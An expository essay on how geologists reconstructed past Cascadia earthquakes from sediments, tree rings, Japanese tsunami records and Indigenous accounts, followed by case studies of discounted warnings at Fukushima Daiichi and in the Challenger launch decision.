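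Their explanation also accounts for the supply of sediment. As the plates converge, they fold and steepen the edge of the slope, so fresh material is always ready to slide in the next earthquake. This makes it much more likely that earthquakes caused these layers. It is weaker evidence that a single earthquake caused the layers at sites hundreds of kilometres apart, which still has to be shown by matching radiocarbon dates. *New research reveals how mega-earthquakes alter the seafloor in the Pacific Northwest* (Nava, December 2026) reports that researchers also identified signs of recent earthquake deformation on the sea floor itself.

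### False positives

A buried soil that looks like evidence of an earthquake can have another cause. At Netarts Bay, in Oregon, geologists found six buried marsh soils, four of them capped with sand, and attributed all six to great earthquakes that suddenly lowered the coast. In 1998 Ian Shennan and colleagues studied the pollen and microscopic shells in the mud in more detail. Many of the organisms that left these remains live only at certain heights relative to the tide, so a sudden drop should appear as a sudden change of species. The team questioned the earthquake explanation for four of the six soils based on this evidence. Personius and Nelson report that researchers have not agreed on how many great earthquakes left traces in the bay's marshes.

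To avoid such mistakes, geologists now ask whether the change from soil to mud was sudden, whether it extends across the marsh, whether the microscopic fossils changed with it, whether other marshes show the same change, and whether a tsunami deposit lies on top of the soil. A local change in the shape of an estuary could pass one or two of these tests, but probably not all five.

Geologists can also attribute sea-floor deposits to the wrong fault, an error that written records can help them detect. Near Cape Mendocino, California, thin layers of mud above the 1700 turbidite probably came from the 1906 San Francisco and 1992 Petrolia earthquakes. Walton and colleagues attribute these layers to earthquakes on faults other than Cascadia's megathrust. If the two earthquakes had happened a thousand years earlier and left no written record, a geologist could easily have counted both as ruptures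 of the subduction zone.

This matters most for the southern end of the fault. *Turbidite Event History* raised the total to 41 earthquakes by adding shorter ruptures to the 19 or 20 long ones. About half of the 41 are small ruptures confined to the south. Much of the evidence for them is fine mud that can be hard to tell from ordinary sediment.

Geologists also miss earthquakes. Walton and colleagues report that an earthquake may need to reach about magnitude 8.4 to lower the land recognisably, while turbidites can form at magnitude 7.1. One of the turbidites in the long sequence has no known counterpart on shore. Either an earthquake formed it without lowering the coast enough to be recognised, or something other than an earthquake formed it. On Vancouver Island, the sea has been falling relative to the land for about 6,000 years. This destroys old marsh soils, so the record of sudden drops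 in the land there typically covers only the last 500 years.

### Current probabilities

The U.S. Geological Survey estimates a 10 to 15% chance that the whole fault will rupture in the next 50 years, based on two models. Using an average interval of about 500 years between ruptures, it gets 10% if it assumes the chance is the same every year, and 15% if it assumes strain builds up again after each rupture, so that the time since the 1700 earthquake matters.

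Southern Cascadia also has partial ruptures, perhaps one every 1,000 years. Adding these to the one event per 500 years gives three per 1,000 years, or one about every 330 years on average. At a constant rate, the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in 50 years would be 14%. The Survey estimates about 30% using a time-dependent model, but warns that nobody is sure how to apply such a model where the fault can break in several ways.

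Other published figures differ partly because they refer to different events. Scientific American's *Risk of giant quake off American west coast goes up* gave a 37% chance in 50 years of a rupture anywhere along the fault, based on all 41 earthquakes. OPB's *Cascadia quake may create ‘emergency situation’ in San Andreas Fault Zone* (2025) quotes the Oregon governor's office as giving a 16 to 22% chance of an earthquake that could reach magnitude 8.7 or more.

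Because these probabilities depend heavily on the dates of past earthquakes, Milliner and colleagues are trying to measure the intervals between earthquakes by dividing the thickness of sediment between two turbidites by the rate at which it settled. For example, 10 centimetres of mud at 2 centimetres a century would mean 500 years. This avoids subtracting one uncertain date from another. If two dates are each uncertain by 150 years, and the errors are independent, the interval between them is uncertain by about 210 years. *Refined Earthquake History at the Cascadia Subduction Zone* (2025) describes a similar effort to date full and partial ruptures over 14,000 years, using longer cores from lakes and the sea floor.

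### An older archive

Nineteen earthquakes in 10,000 years is a count of past events over a known period, so it is frequency evidence. The Survey enters this count into the same constant-rate formula that it uses for the deep earthquakes under Puget Sound, which people felt and seismographs measured. Atwater and the turbidite researchers added an older record, which covers about fifty times as many years as the written one.

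The count depends on other kinds of evidence. Recognising a buried marsh as the mark of an earthquake required understanding how a locked fault bends the land and having seen the same thing at Portage. Although traces come only from events that happened, they provide more than a rate. A single trace that nothing else can explain proves that the fault can produce a great earthquake, and the amount of sinking and the reach of the sand help engineers judge what the next one will do.

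Digging was informative because it could have raised or lowered the estimate of the hazard. The estimate could have fallen if geologists had cored the whole coast and found only unbroken peat spanning thousands of years.

A similar search cannot help with a hazard whose cause is new. Sediment from before computers existed would contain no trace of an AI catastrophe, whether the present risk was negligible or enormous. For such hazards, the more useful part of Cascadia's history is 1984, when geologists had only a mechanism, a comparison with other subduction zones and measurements of strain.

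## Written and oral testimony

Geologists could not tell from mud and drowned trees whether the Cascadia fault last broke all at once, in an earthquake of about magnitude 9 around 1700, or in pieces, in several earthquakes of about magnitude 8 over a decade or two. The best evidence came from Japan, where officials, merchants and villagers had written about a strange flood.

### The flood of January 1700

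An orphan tsunami is a recorded tsunami with no known parent earthquake nearby. The one in 1700 struck nearly 1,000 kilometres of Japan's Pacific coast, and Atwater and colleagues went through the surviving accounts place by place. In the port of Kuwagasaki, the water destroyed 13 houses and set off a fire that burned 20 more, while the villagers escaped to the hills. Farther south, at Ōtsuchi, it damaged houses, fields and salt kilns. Near Tanabe, at the southwestern end, it flooded rice paddies and a government storehouse. The headman of Miho advised the old and the young to go to a shrine on high ground. He and a merchant in Tsugaruishi both remarked that there had been no earthquake.

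These witnesses were not fully independent. Scribes in Morioka castle copied the reports from both Kuwagasaki and Ōtsuchi, and the merchant in Tsugaruishi knew of the flood and fire at Kuwagasaki only by hearsay. Near Nakaminato, high waves started an accident that killed two sailors and sank 470 bales of rice, though a storm did most of the harm. The captain had a reason to stress the waves, because he needed an official certificate to clear his crew of blame. But officials investigated before they signed it, and the mayor of Tanabe had no such reason to report flooded paddies in his own district.

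Japanese scientists had known about the puzzle for decades. After a tsunami from Chile struck Japan in 1960, Ninomiya Saburo, of the weather station in Miyako, matched the tsunamis of 1687, 1730 and 1751 with South American earthquakes, but he found no earthquake to explain the one in 1700.

### Tracing the waves to Cascadia

*Time and size of a giant earthquake in Cascadia* (Satake, Shimazaki and colleagues, 1996) proposed Cascadia as the source of the flood in Japan. The researchers first ruled out a storm surge. Typhoons between August and October cause most of Japan's surges, and people in central Japan recorded sunny or cloudy weather on the days of the flood. The water also rose by similar amounts at places far apart.

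To estimate the heights, the team took measurements at the places in the documents. A flooded storehouse floor, for example, shows roughly how high the sea must have come. They arrived at 2 to 3 metres at Miyako, which adjoined Kuwagasaki, 3 metres at Ōtsuchi and 2 metres at Tanabe. They then used a formula that relates the size of a distant earthquake to the waves it sends to Japan:

M = log₁₀ H + B

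Here H is the average height of the waves in metres, and B is a constant for each source region, worked out from modern tsunamis. With H = 2 and the South American value of B, 8.8, the magnitude is 0.3 + 8.8, or 9.1. The team made the same calculation for the other likely sources, allowing an error of about 0.1:

| Possible source | Magnitude needed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| South America | 9.0–9.1 | Written records there include no such earthquake in January 1700 |
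| Alaska and the Aleutians | 9.3–9.4 | No written or geological trace, and the magnitude 9.2 earthquake of 1964 mostly raised waves under 0.3 metres in Japan |
| Kamchatka | 8.8–8.9 | No written or geological trace, and waves from there get smaller southward along Japan |

The evidence against South America as the source of the 1700 tsunami is strong, because people there recorded the earthquakes behind the tsunamis of 1687, 1730 and 1751 but none from 1700. The lack of a record from Kamchatka is almost worthless as evidence, because the oldest written record of an earthquake there dates from 1737. The main reason to exclude Kamchatka is that the water at Tanabe was nearly as high as it was 1,000 kilometres to the northeast. Cascadia also had buried soils and dead forests from about the right time, while the other regions had no known trace of a great earthquake then.

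According to the earliest report, the water reached Japan at about midnight on 27 January. A tsunami takes about ten hours to cross from Cascadia, so the earthquake would have struck at about nine in the evening on 26 January, Cascadia time.

Nobody had a value of B for Cascadia, because no modern tsunami had come from there. Satake and colleagues therefore simulated the waves on a computer, using the real shape of the sea floor. A magnitude 8 earthquake raised the water in Japan by only 0.3 metres, which people could easily have missed at night. A magnitude 9 earthquake along the whole zone raised it by 2 metres. A magnitude 8.2 earthquake near Japan in 1994 supported the smaller figure, sending waves of 0.3 metres or less across the Pacific to the coasts of California, Oregon and Washington. A series of magnitude 8 earthquakes in Cascadia would therefore have sent Japan only small waves,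 none of which would have wrecked houses.

The wave heights inferred from the documents are uncertain. A later study, described in innovations-report's *1700 Japan tsunami linked to massive North American quake*, put the highest waves at up to 5 metres. But such errors have little effect on the estimated magnitude, because doubling the wave height in the formula adds only 0.3.

### The tree-ring test

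The match led to a risky prediction about trees in Washington. If the earthquake struck on 26 January 1700, the trees it drowned should have finished their growth ring for 1699 and never started one for 1700. A final ring from 1697, or from 1703 in most of the trees, would have been strong evidence against the match.

Such a test means more if the prediction came first. According to the University of Washington's *Tree ring study enables researchers to link massive American earthquake to Japanese tsunami* (1997), David Yamaguchi first used rings in dead cedars to show that the earthquake came after 1690. Minze Stuiver then used precise radiocarbon measurements to narrow the date to between 1695 and 1710, which led the Japanese team to consider Cascadia. Appenzeller notes in *The Tsunami of 1700* (1996) that Satake had reported the match by 1995. Satake's paper appeared in January 1996, and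 the exact tree-ring dates followed in October 1997.

*Tree-ring dating the 1700 Cascadia earthquake* (Yamaguchi, Atwater and colleagues, 1997) describes how researchers used a dozen cedar stumps to date the earthquake. They dug up the roots because the outer rings of the trunks had mostly worn away, while some buried roots still had their bark. They matched the pattern of wide and narrow rings in the trunks to a series from old cedars on an island in Willapa Bay, which went back to the year 993, and then traced or matched the rings from trunk to root. As a check, they took wood that the rings dated to 1645–1655 and had it radiocarbon-dated, which gave 1648–1671.

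Six of the twelve stumps gave no clear date. In the other six, spread along about 100 kilometres of coast, the last ring was from 1699. Another cedar, at the Copalis River, had a root that kept growing until 1708. It may have survived longer because that root was higher relative to the tides than those of the trees that died in 1699. *Tree-ring evidence for an A.D. 1700 Cascadia earthquake in Washington* (1997) examined trees that had lived through the event. Changes in the width and structure of their rings also suggested a disturbance between the growing seasons of 1699 and 1700.

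The trees' death could have matched the tsunami's date by luck. Satake and colleagues described the local evidence as placing the earthquake within a decade or two of 1700, which is a window of 480 months if taken as 1680 to 1720. The rings narrowed the trees' death to about ten months, from August 1699 to May 1700. If the trees had died at a random time in the window, unrelated to the tsunami, the probability that those ten months would include January 1700 is 10/480, or about 2%. With Stuiver's narrower window of 15 years, the probability is 10/180, or about 6%. The second figure is fairer, because the Japanese team already had Stuiver's dates when they proposed the match.

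If the match was right, the test was almost certain to succeed, so the likelihood ratio is about 18 with the narrower window. Someone who began at even odds would end at about 95%. This assumes that every date in the window was equally likely beforehand, that knowing the hoped-for answer did not influence the people reading the rings, and that there was only one tsunami to match. Atwater and colleagues list four other tsunamis that reached Japan from across the Pacific between 1603 and 1867, or about one every 66 years. At that rate, a 15-year window would contain an unrelated tsunami about 20% of the time. However, all four came from known earthquakes in South America, so a tsunami with no known source should be rarer.

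The trees provided a check only on the earthquake's date. Atwater said at the time that they did not settle its size, for which the Japanese wave heights remained the main evidence.

### Accounts from the Cascadia coast

Some Indigenous accounts of great floods in Cascadia were in print more than a century before anyone studied the mud there for evidence of them. In 1868 James Swan, a judge who wrote about the peoples of the coast, published a story from a Makah chief. In the story, the sea drained from Neah Bay, in northwestern Washington, over four days, then rose until it covered everything but the mountaintops. Canoes came down in the trees, and many people died. The chief told Swan that this had happened "a long time ago" but "not at a very remote period".

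Heaton and Snavely (1985), in *Possible Tsunami Along the Northwestern Coast of the United States Inferred from Indian Traditions*, asked whether the flood in the chief's story could have been a tsunami. The sea's sudden retreat and its return in a strong current fit one well. A distant earthquake seemed an unlikely source, since the 1964 Alaska tsunami reached only about 1.3 metres at Neah Bay. But no tsunami lasts four days, warms the water or covers a cape more than 400 metres high, and the chief did not mention shaking. Heaton and Snavely warned that the story might be entirely fictional.

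Swan distrusted most of the old stories he heard. Almost everyone he asked about a Spanish settlement that had existed at Neah Bay only 73 years earlier gave a different version. But he believed the flood story because two other peoples, the Quileute and the Chemakum, told it too, and because there was beach sand under the turf where the sea was supposed to have flowed.

McMillan and Hutchinson (2002), in *When the Mountain Dwarfs Danced*, note that four was a ritually important number along this coast, so "four days" may have been a storytelling convention. They also caution against reading every flood story as an account of a tsunami, since some attribute the flood to continuous rain and others to a beaver. They find a few accounts specific enough to treat as history, including one about the destruction of a village at Pachena Bay, on Vancouver Island.

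Chief Louis Nookmis, of the Huu-ay-aht First Nation, told the Pachena Bay story in 1964. In his account, the land shook at night, and a wave then drowned everyone in the village, while people living on high ground survived. Ludwin, Dennis and colleagues (2005), in *Dating the 1700 Cascadia Earthquake*, report that a new translation made it possible to date the event to between 1640 and 1740. Nookmis told the story after the Alaskan tsunami of that year had struck Vancouver Island, which might have influenced his account. But he could not have taken the night-time shaking from Satake's calculation, which came three decades later. That detail alone is weak evidence, because an earthquake has about an even chance of striking at night.

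Ludwin and colleagues knew of many stories that mentioned shaking or flooding from the sea. They chose 40, fewer than a third, and could estimate dates for nine. In one of the nine, Annie Miner Petersen, who was 73 in 1913, recalled that her grandfather had seen an old survivor of the flood. To turn such remarks into dates, the team assumed that a generation lasts 15 to 40 years, that nobody remembers events from before the age of five, that nobody lives past 100 and that an "old" person is at least 40. These assumptions put the flood in Petersen's story between 1690 and 1805.

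The midpoints of the nine ranges average 1690, or 1701 without the earliest and latest. These averages are less precise than they look, because the ranges are about 175 years wide on average and their midpoints run from 1558 to 1748. The overlap between the ranges is more informative. All nine include the years 1690 to 1715, so they could all refer to the same event. Even so, people telling stories between 1860 and 1964 about events several generations back would often produce ranges that included 1700. The researchers also knew the earthquake's date when they chose which stories to use. The nine ranges are consistent with an earthquake in 1700, but they are a much weaker test of that date than the tree rings.

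A lack of stories is weak evidence too. *Cascadia Megathrust Earthquakes in Pacific Northwest Indian Myths and Legends* reports that a search of an index of myths found nothing definitely linked to a tsunami on the coasts of Washington and Oregon. But systematic collection began only in the 1860s, and Ludwin and colleagues note that as much as 95% of the region's oral tradition may have disappeared. If 20 communities had each kept one clear tsunami story, and each story had a 5% chance of reaching print, the chance that none did would be 36%.

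### What smong did on Simeulue

An oral tradition on the Indonesian island of Simeulue proved effective in a severe disaster. After a tsunami killed many islanders in 1907, survivors' families kept telling the story, using the local word *smong*. The lesson was to run to the hills immediately if the sea drew back after a strong earthquake.

Simeulue lies close to where the giant Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 began. In a 2006 study of the island, Brian McAdoo and colleagues reported that only seven of its roughly 78,000 people died in the tsunami. At Langi, a village of about 800 people in the north, everyone survived, although the waves arrived within about ten minutes of the shaking, too soon for an official warning. Across Indonesia, about 167,000 people died or went missing.

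The tradition probably does not deserve all the credit, because many villages had hills nearby. It is still good evidence that a community can preserve a useful account of a disaster for 97 years. A story can pass from a witness to a grandchild in about that time, so the tradition is little evidence of what survives for several centuries or longer.

### The dispute over very old stories

Some researchers think oral traditions can preserve events from thousands of years ago. Language Log's *The tyranny of literacy* gives the example of the Klamath people of Oregon, who tell of a spirit that pulled a volcano down on a demon, creating Crater Lake. The volcano collapsed about 7,700 years ago, so the story may have been passed down through perhaps 300 generations.

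The historian David Henige disputes such claims in *Impossible to Disprove Yet Impossible to Believe* (2009). He could not find the Crater Lake story in several major collections of Klamath myths, and he argues that it may have reached print 50 or 60 years after Europeans arrived. By then, traders and missionaries had brought their own stories, including Noah's flood, and people could learn about their own traditions from books. Epidemics had also killed many people who might have passed stories on. Henige compares oral tradition to a wiki on which only the latest version survives, so nobody can check what an earlier teller said.

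Writing doesn't always prevent this kind of change. Atwater and colleagues trace the sources of a famous Japanese tale, written by Lafcadio Hearn, in which a village elder feels a weak earthquake, sees the sea withdraw and burns his rice harvest to draw everyone uphill. Hearn combined two disasters, taking the weak earthquake from 1896 and the fires from 1854, when a 34-year-old man lit rice straw after a violent earthquake and is said to have guided nine people to safety, while 36 others died. Hearn published the story in 1897, only 43 years after the fires, and a monument in Seattle now presents it as true.

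Defenders of very old traditions reply that some societies have ways of catching errors. In the Long Now Foundation's *10000 years of oral narrative*, the linguist Nicholas Reid says relationships across generations helped Aboriginal Australians keep their stories accurate. He and the geographer Patrick Nunn think some of those stories describe the rise of the sea after the last ice age. Sapiens describes an Aboriginal story about hunting giant birds while volcanoes erupted, and scientists have dated rocks from eruptions in the area to between 5,000 and 10,000 years ago. But this cross-generational checking seems to be specific to Australia, so one cannot assume that people in Cascadia checked their stories the same way.

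A story's match with the geological evidence is less convincing if the storytellers could see the same landscape. People living beside a huge crater might guess that a mountain had collapsed there, just as people who found beach sand under the turf near Neah Bay might invent a flood to explain it. Collectors wrote down the Cascadia stories between 160 and 264 years after the earthquake, so these stories are much younger than the ones Henige mainly criticizes. His point about outside influence still applies, especially to the flood stories.

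### How much weight testimony deserves

Agreement between witnesses is much stronger evidence when they did not get the story from one another. Suppose an account of a great wave is three times as probable if the wave happened as if it did not. Four independent accounts then give a likelihood ratio of 3⁴, or 81, while four retellings of one account still give only 3. The accounts from towns in Japan were fairly close to independent, because officials described damage in their own districts. The Makah, Quileute and Chemakum versions may have had a single source. The Quileute and Chemakum told the story to explain how they had once been one people and then drifted apart.

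A detail is also more credible if the witness had no reason to invent it. The headman of Miho gained nothing by noting that he had felt no earthquake, and he could not have known that this would help to identify an earthquake in North America. McMillan and Hutchinson note that in stories from the Tolowa and Coos peoples, the great waves follow breaches of accepted behaviour. Such a story might preserve the memory of a real wave, but it could also have begun as a warning about conduct.

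A date lets people test an account against evidence the witness never saw. The Japanese records gave a day and an hour, so a few tree roots could have disproved the match with Cascadia. An account that places a flood seven generations ago can fit almost any earthquake in a span of a century or more.

By these standards, Heaton and Snavely were right to be cautious in 1985, when nobody had yet reported buried soils to check the stories against. The stories carried little weight in hazard assessments, and McMillan and Hutchinson found that few academic researchers had given them much credibility. But an account too weak to change an estimate much can still be a good reason to look for better evidence. Swan had described where to find the sand, so someone in the 1870s could have examined it for signs of a tsunami, much as geologists in Japan later searched for sand from a tsunami that a court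 chronicle dated to 869.

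## How decision-makers discounted the warnings

According to the court chronicle, an earthquake in 869 was so strong that people in northeast Japan could not stay standing, and the sea then flooded a vast area. On 11 March 2011, another tsunami struck the same coast, killed about 19,000 people and flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down. The plant's main buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. Almost three years before the disaster, engineers at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there.

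### From the sand to the calculation

Around 1990, geologists began to report sand left by the Jogan tsunami of 869. *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami* (Okamura, 2012) describes how a team at Japan's geological survey then mapped it. On the Sendai Plain, the sand reached at least 4 kilometres inland from the present shore. The shore in 869 was 1 to 1.5 kilometres farther inland than today's, so the water had crossed at least 2.5 kilometres of land. Other layers of sand suggested that such floods happened about every 500 years. At a constant rate, that gives about an 8% chance of one during the 40-year life of a power plant.

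To estimate the size of the earthquake, the team simulated the floods that different faults would cause and compared them with where the sand lay. A magnitude 8.4 earthquake, with 7 metres of slip on a fault 200 kilometres long and 100 wide, would have flooded all the places where sand was found. This magnitude was a minimum, because the water might have gone farther than the sand and nobody knew how far north or south the flood had reached.

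In July 2002, a Japanese government body called the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that a "tsunami earthquake", which raises much larger waves than its shaking would suggest, could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench from northern Honshu to the Boso peninsula near Tokyo. The records of the past 400 years held three near the trench, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, but none off Fukushima. The Headquarters included that stretch because the plate boundary had the same shape throughout. Three events in 400 years give a 20% chance of another somewhere along the trench within 30 years, and the Headquarters put the chance for any one 200-kilometre section at about 6%.

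Disaster-prevention staff in the Cabinet Office would have preferred to keep this assessment unpublished, according to a Tokyo High Court judgment. They feared that a forecast for places with no recorded tsunami earthquake could not justify heavy spending, and they got the Headquarters to add a warning about its limited data. In 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. The national disaster council and the prefectures of Fukushima and Ibaraki did not plan for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima.

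Regulators had told utilities in 2006 to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, so TEPCO had to consider the risk of a large tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi. Its engineers moved the fault model for the 1896 Sanriku earthquake to the sea off Fukushima and calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. The plant's original permit had assumed 3.1 metres, based on the tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960, and a review in 2002 had raised that to 5.7 metres.

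On 10 June 2008 the engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. It surprised everyone in the room. A wall alone could keep out such a wave only if TEPCO built it about 10 metres high, on ground already 10 metres above sea level. The engineers' handout included a 2004 survey in which seismologists, on average, gave a weight of 0.6 to the view that tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that they could not happen off Fukushima.

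### The referral and the missed announcement

On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, which would take about three years. Until then TEPCO would check the plant with the society's 2002 method, which included no such earthquake off Fukushima. In a planning paper they then showed to other utilities, TEPCO's staff conceded that they could not refute the government's assessment. They proposed carrying out whatever protective work was feasible before the society finished.

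The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) found no sign that TEPCO added protection because of the new figures. The company raised some seawater pumps in 2009, but only because better data on tides and the sea floor had increased the old method's result from 5.7 to 6.1 metres.

In June 2009, Yukinobu Okamura, director of the geological survey's earthquake research centre, protested to a government panel reviewing the plant. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) reports that Okamura asked why nobody had mentioned the Jogan tsunami and told the panel, "I find it unacceptable." The survey submitted its results to the Headquarters in spring 2010. The Headquarters spent about a year evaluating them together with the rest of the trench and planned to announce its conclusions in April 2011.

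On 7 March 2011 TEPCO gave the nuclear regulator a three-page briefing on studies that suggested a tsunami could reach 10 metres, and promised a new assessment of the plant by October. The tsunami came four days later. Okamura regrets the timing but does not claim that an announcement would have saved the plant, since building defences takes time.

### TEPCO's reasons

After the accident, TEPCO told Nuclear Engineering International that the 2008 calculation was a voluntary trial "assuming severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". A wave source model specifies where the sea floor moves and by how much. TEPCO's staff told the National Research Council committee that there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, and that neither the engineering society nor government agencies had placed a large tsunami source there. The 2002 assessment clearly contradicts the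 claim about government agencies.

The lack of any recorded tsunami earthquake in the section off Fukushima was weak evidence that one could not happen there. If the Headquarters' 6% estimate was right, the section still had about a 44% chance of going 400 years without one. A gap that long was therefore only 2.3 times as likely if such earthquakes were impossible there as if the estimate was right.

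TEPCO was right that its assumptions were severe. The engineers had put the fault where it would do the plant most harm, so many earthquakes of the same size would have produced a smaller wave there. But they took the earthquake itself from the engineering society, which already used it farther north, and they told Muto that it would be hard to justify using any other if the assessment was correct. A milder trial based on the 1677 earthquake still put the water more than 3 metres above the plant's 10-metre ground level.

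TEPCO also searched for sand left by the Jogan tsunami. It found some north of the plant, at heights of 0.5 to 4 metres, but none in the south of Fukushima prefecture. Finding no sand after a search is better evidence of a low tsunami than a gap in the archives, but sand survives for a thousand years only in favourable places, so its absence from a few sites does not show that the sea stayed low there. The search ran from November 2009 to March 2010, according to TEPCO's timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, so its result cannot have been a reason for the decision of July 2008.

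The Jogan evidence alone did not imply that the main buildings, which stood on ground at 10 metres, would flood. In 2008, TEPCO's draft model of the 869 Jogan earthquake produced waves of 8.7 to 9.2 metres, high enough to swamp the emergency seawater pumps at 4 metres but not to reach the main buildings.

The caution of Okamura's team therefore mattered. The 2011 earthquake reached magnitude 9.0, releasing about eight times the energy of an 8.4. Okamura defends the lower figure by arguing that people would have ignored a larger one without clear evidence, and that geologists lose credibility when they overstate. The team learned only from the 2011 flood that seawater can travel 1 to 2 kilometres beyond the farthest sand it deposits. The defence is reasonable for a scientific paper, but a minimum is a poor basis for designing a nuclear plant. Engineers also needed to know how much larger the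 earthquake could plausibly have been.

### How the courts judged the same evidence

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion according to Fortune (2022), in a suit shareholders brought on the company's behalf. The court found the 2002 assessment "scientifically credible", according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). It also thought TEPCO could have made the key rooms watertight in about two years. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the court said other utilities had already sealed rooms at their plants.

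The criminal courts had taken the opposite view of the assessment. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel forced three executives to stand trial for negligence, partly over the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. According to *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, the trial court doubted in 2019 that the assessment was objectively reliable. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro final on 5 March 2025, by which time the third defendant had died.

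In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13 trillion yen award. The court did not require the executives to have foreseen a wave as large as the real one, since any water above the 10-metre ground could have cut the power. But it reasoned that if such a wave might come at any time, the executives would have had to shut the plant down rather than raise the defences while the reactors ran. It therefore required evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown to everyone affected. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants met about 23% of its region's electricity demand, and fuel for the replacement power stations cost more than ten times as much per unit.

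In applying that standard, the judges considered the C grade, the added warning and the disaster council's decision to leave the earthquake out. They also held that engineers in 2008 would have started with sea walls and not relied on sealed buildings alone.

This reasoning does not allow for evidence that is too weak to justify closing a plant but strong enough to justify moving a generator. The National Research Council committee listed several modest measures, such as putting batteries, switchgear and backup equipment on higher ground. It thought these might have reduced the damage and given the operators more time, though they might not have saved the plant. The High Court had to decide whether the executives owed damages, which is a different question from how probable the wave was.

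MarketBeat reported that the shareholders planned to appeal to the Supreme Court. In separate suits by evacuees, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable. According to a Ministry of Justice summary, the Tokyo High Court held in January 2024 that nobody could have foreseen a wave above the site's ground level from an earthquake the size of Jogan. MEXT's *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧* (2026), a list of cases from Japan's science ministry, shows that this judgment became final in January 2026.

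Courts still order TEPCO to compensate evacuees, including 103 people in September 2026 (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026). Such awards are weak evidence of whether TEPCO could have foreseen the accident, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault.

### Challenger and the meaning of a near miss

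Unlike TEPCO's managers, who had no flooded reactor of their own to learn from, NASA's managers had seen damage to a series of rockets, and many took it as reassurance. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the design allowed for no damage to them.

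On space shuttle flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded some of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case to a third of the depth at which tests showed a ring would fail. Managers concluded that they had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this in an appendix to its 1986 report. He argued that if a bridge is supposed to carry a load without cracking and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, and that the erosion showed engineers did not understand the joint.

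A near miss is evidence of both how often trouble starts and how often it becomes a disaster. The commission counted O-ring damage on seven of the 24 earlier flights, so trouble was common. None ended in disaster, but seven cases are very few. Even if damage had a 35% chance of destroying the shuttle each time, there would have been a 5% chance of surviving all seven flights. The managers treated those flights as a measurement of the margin of safety.

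Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, interpreted the damage differently. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the company could lose a shuttle and its crew if it did not fix the joint. On the night before the launch, Boisjoly and other engineers argued that cold would stiffen the rings and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The forecast temperature was far lower. NASA officials objected that the data were inconclusive because damage had also occurred on a warm day, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

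Both sides had looked mainly at the flights with damage. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Nobody had compiled this information that night, although it was available.

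Feynman also found that people inside the programme disagreed about the risk by a factor of a thousand:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | Judgement, and the belief that a crewed vehicle had to be nearly certain to succeed |
| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 | Experience with the parts |
| Range safety officer | 1 in 25, or perhaps 1 in 50 for mature designs | 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets |

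NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one. The first 24 flights were safe, but this did little to settle the dispute, because 24 safe flights had a 79% chance of occurring at the engineers' figure and almost a 100% chance at the managers', a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 in the managers' favour. The loss of the 25th flight favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

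The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers followed the rules rather than knowingly gambling, and that each flight that returned with slight damage made such damage seem normal. Experiments support part of her account. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the failed one, although all three had made the same decisions. Tinsley and colleagues later found that people became more cautious when a near miss came with vivid signs that things had almost gone wrong.

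### Habits that weaken a warning

Several habits recur in the two cases, though the evidence for them varies in quality.

One explanation is that decision-makers were waiting for an official finding. Okamura thought local governments would have found it hard to act before the Headquarters announced its evaluation. When reporters asked about the briefing of 7 March, a TEPCO spokeswoman replied that the government had not ordered immediate action and that "none of the findings were conclusive". But waiting can't explain everything, because the 2002 assessment was already an official finding, and TEPCO responded to it by asking another body for a further opinion.

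That response put the burden of proof on the people giving the warning. TEPCO's staff admitted that they could not refute the assessment, yet the older method remained in force until someone proved it wrong. Boisjoly described the same reversal to the commission, saying that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". The evidence for this habit is good because it comes from internal papers and sworn testimony, though two disasters can't show how common it is.

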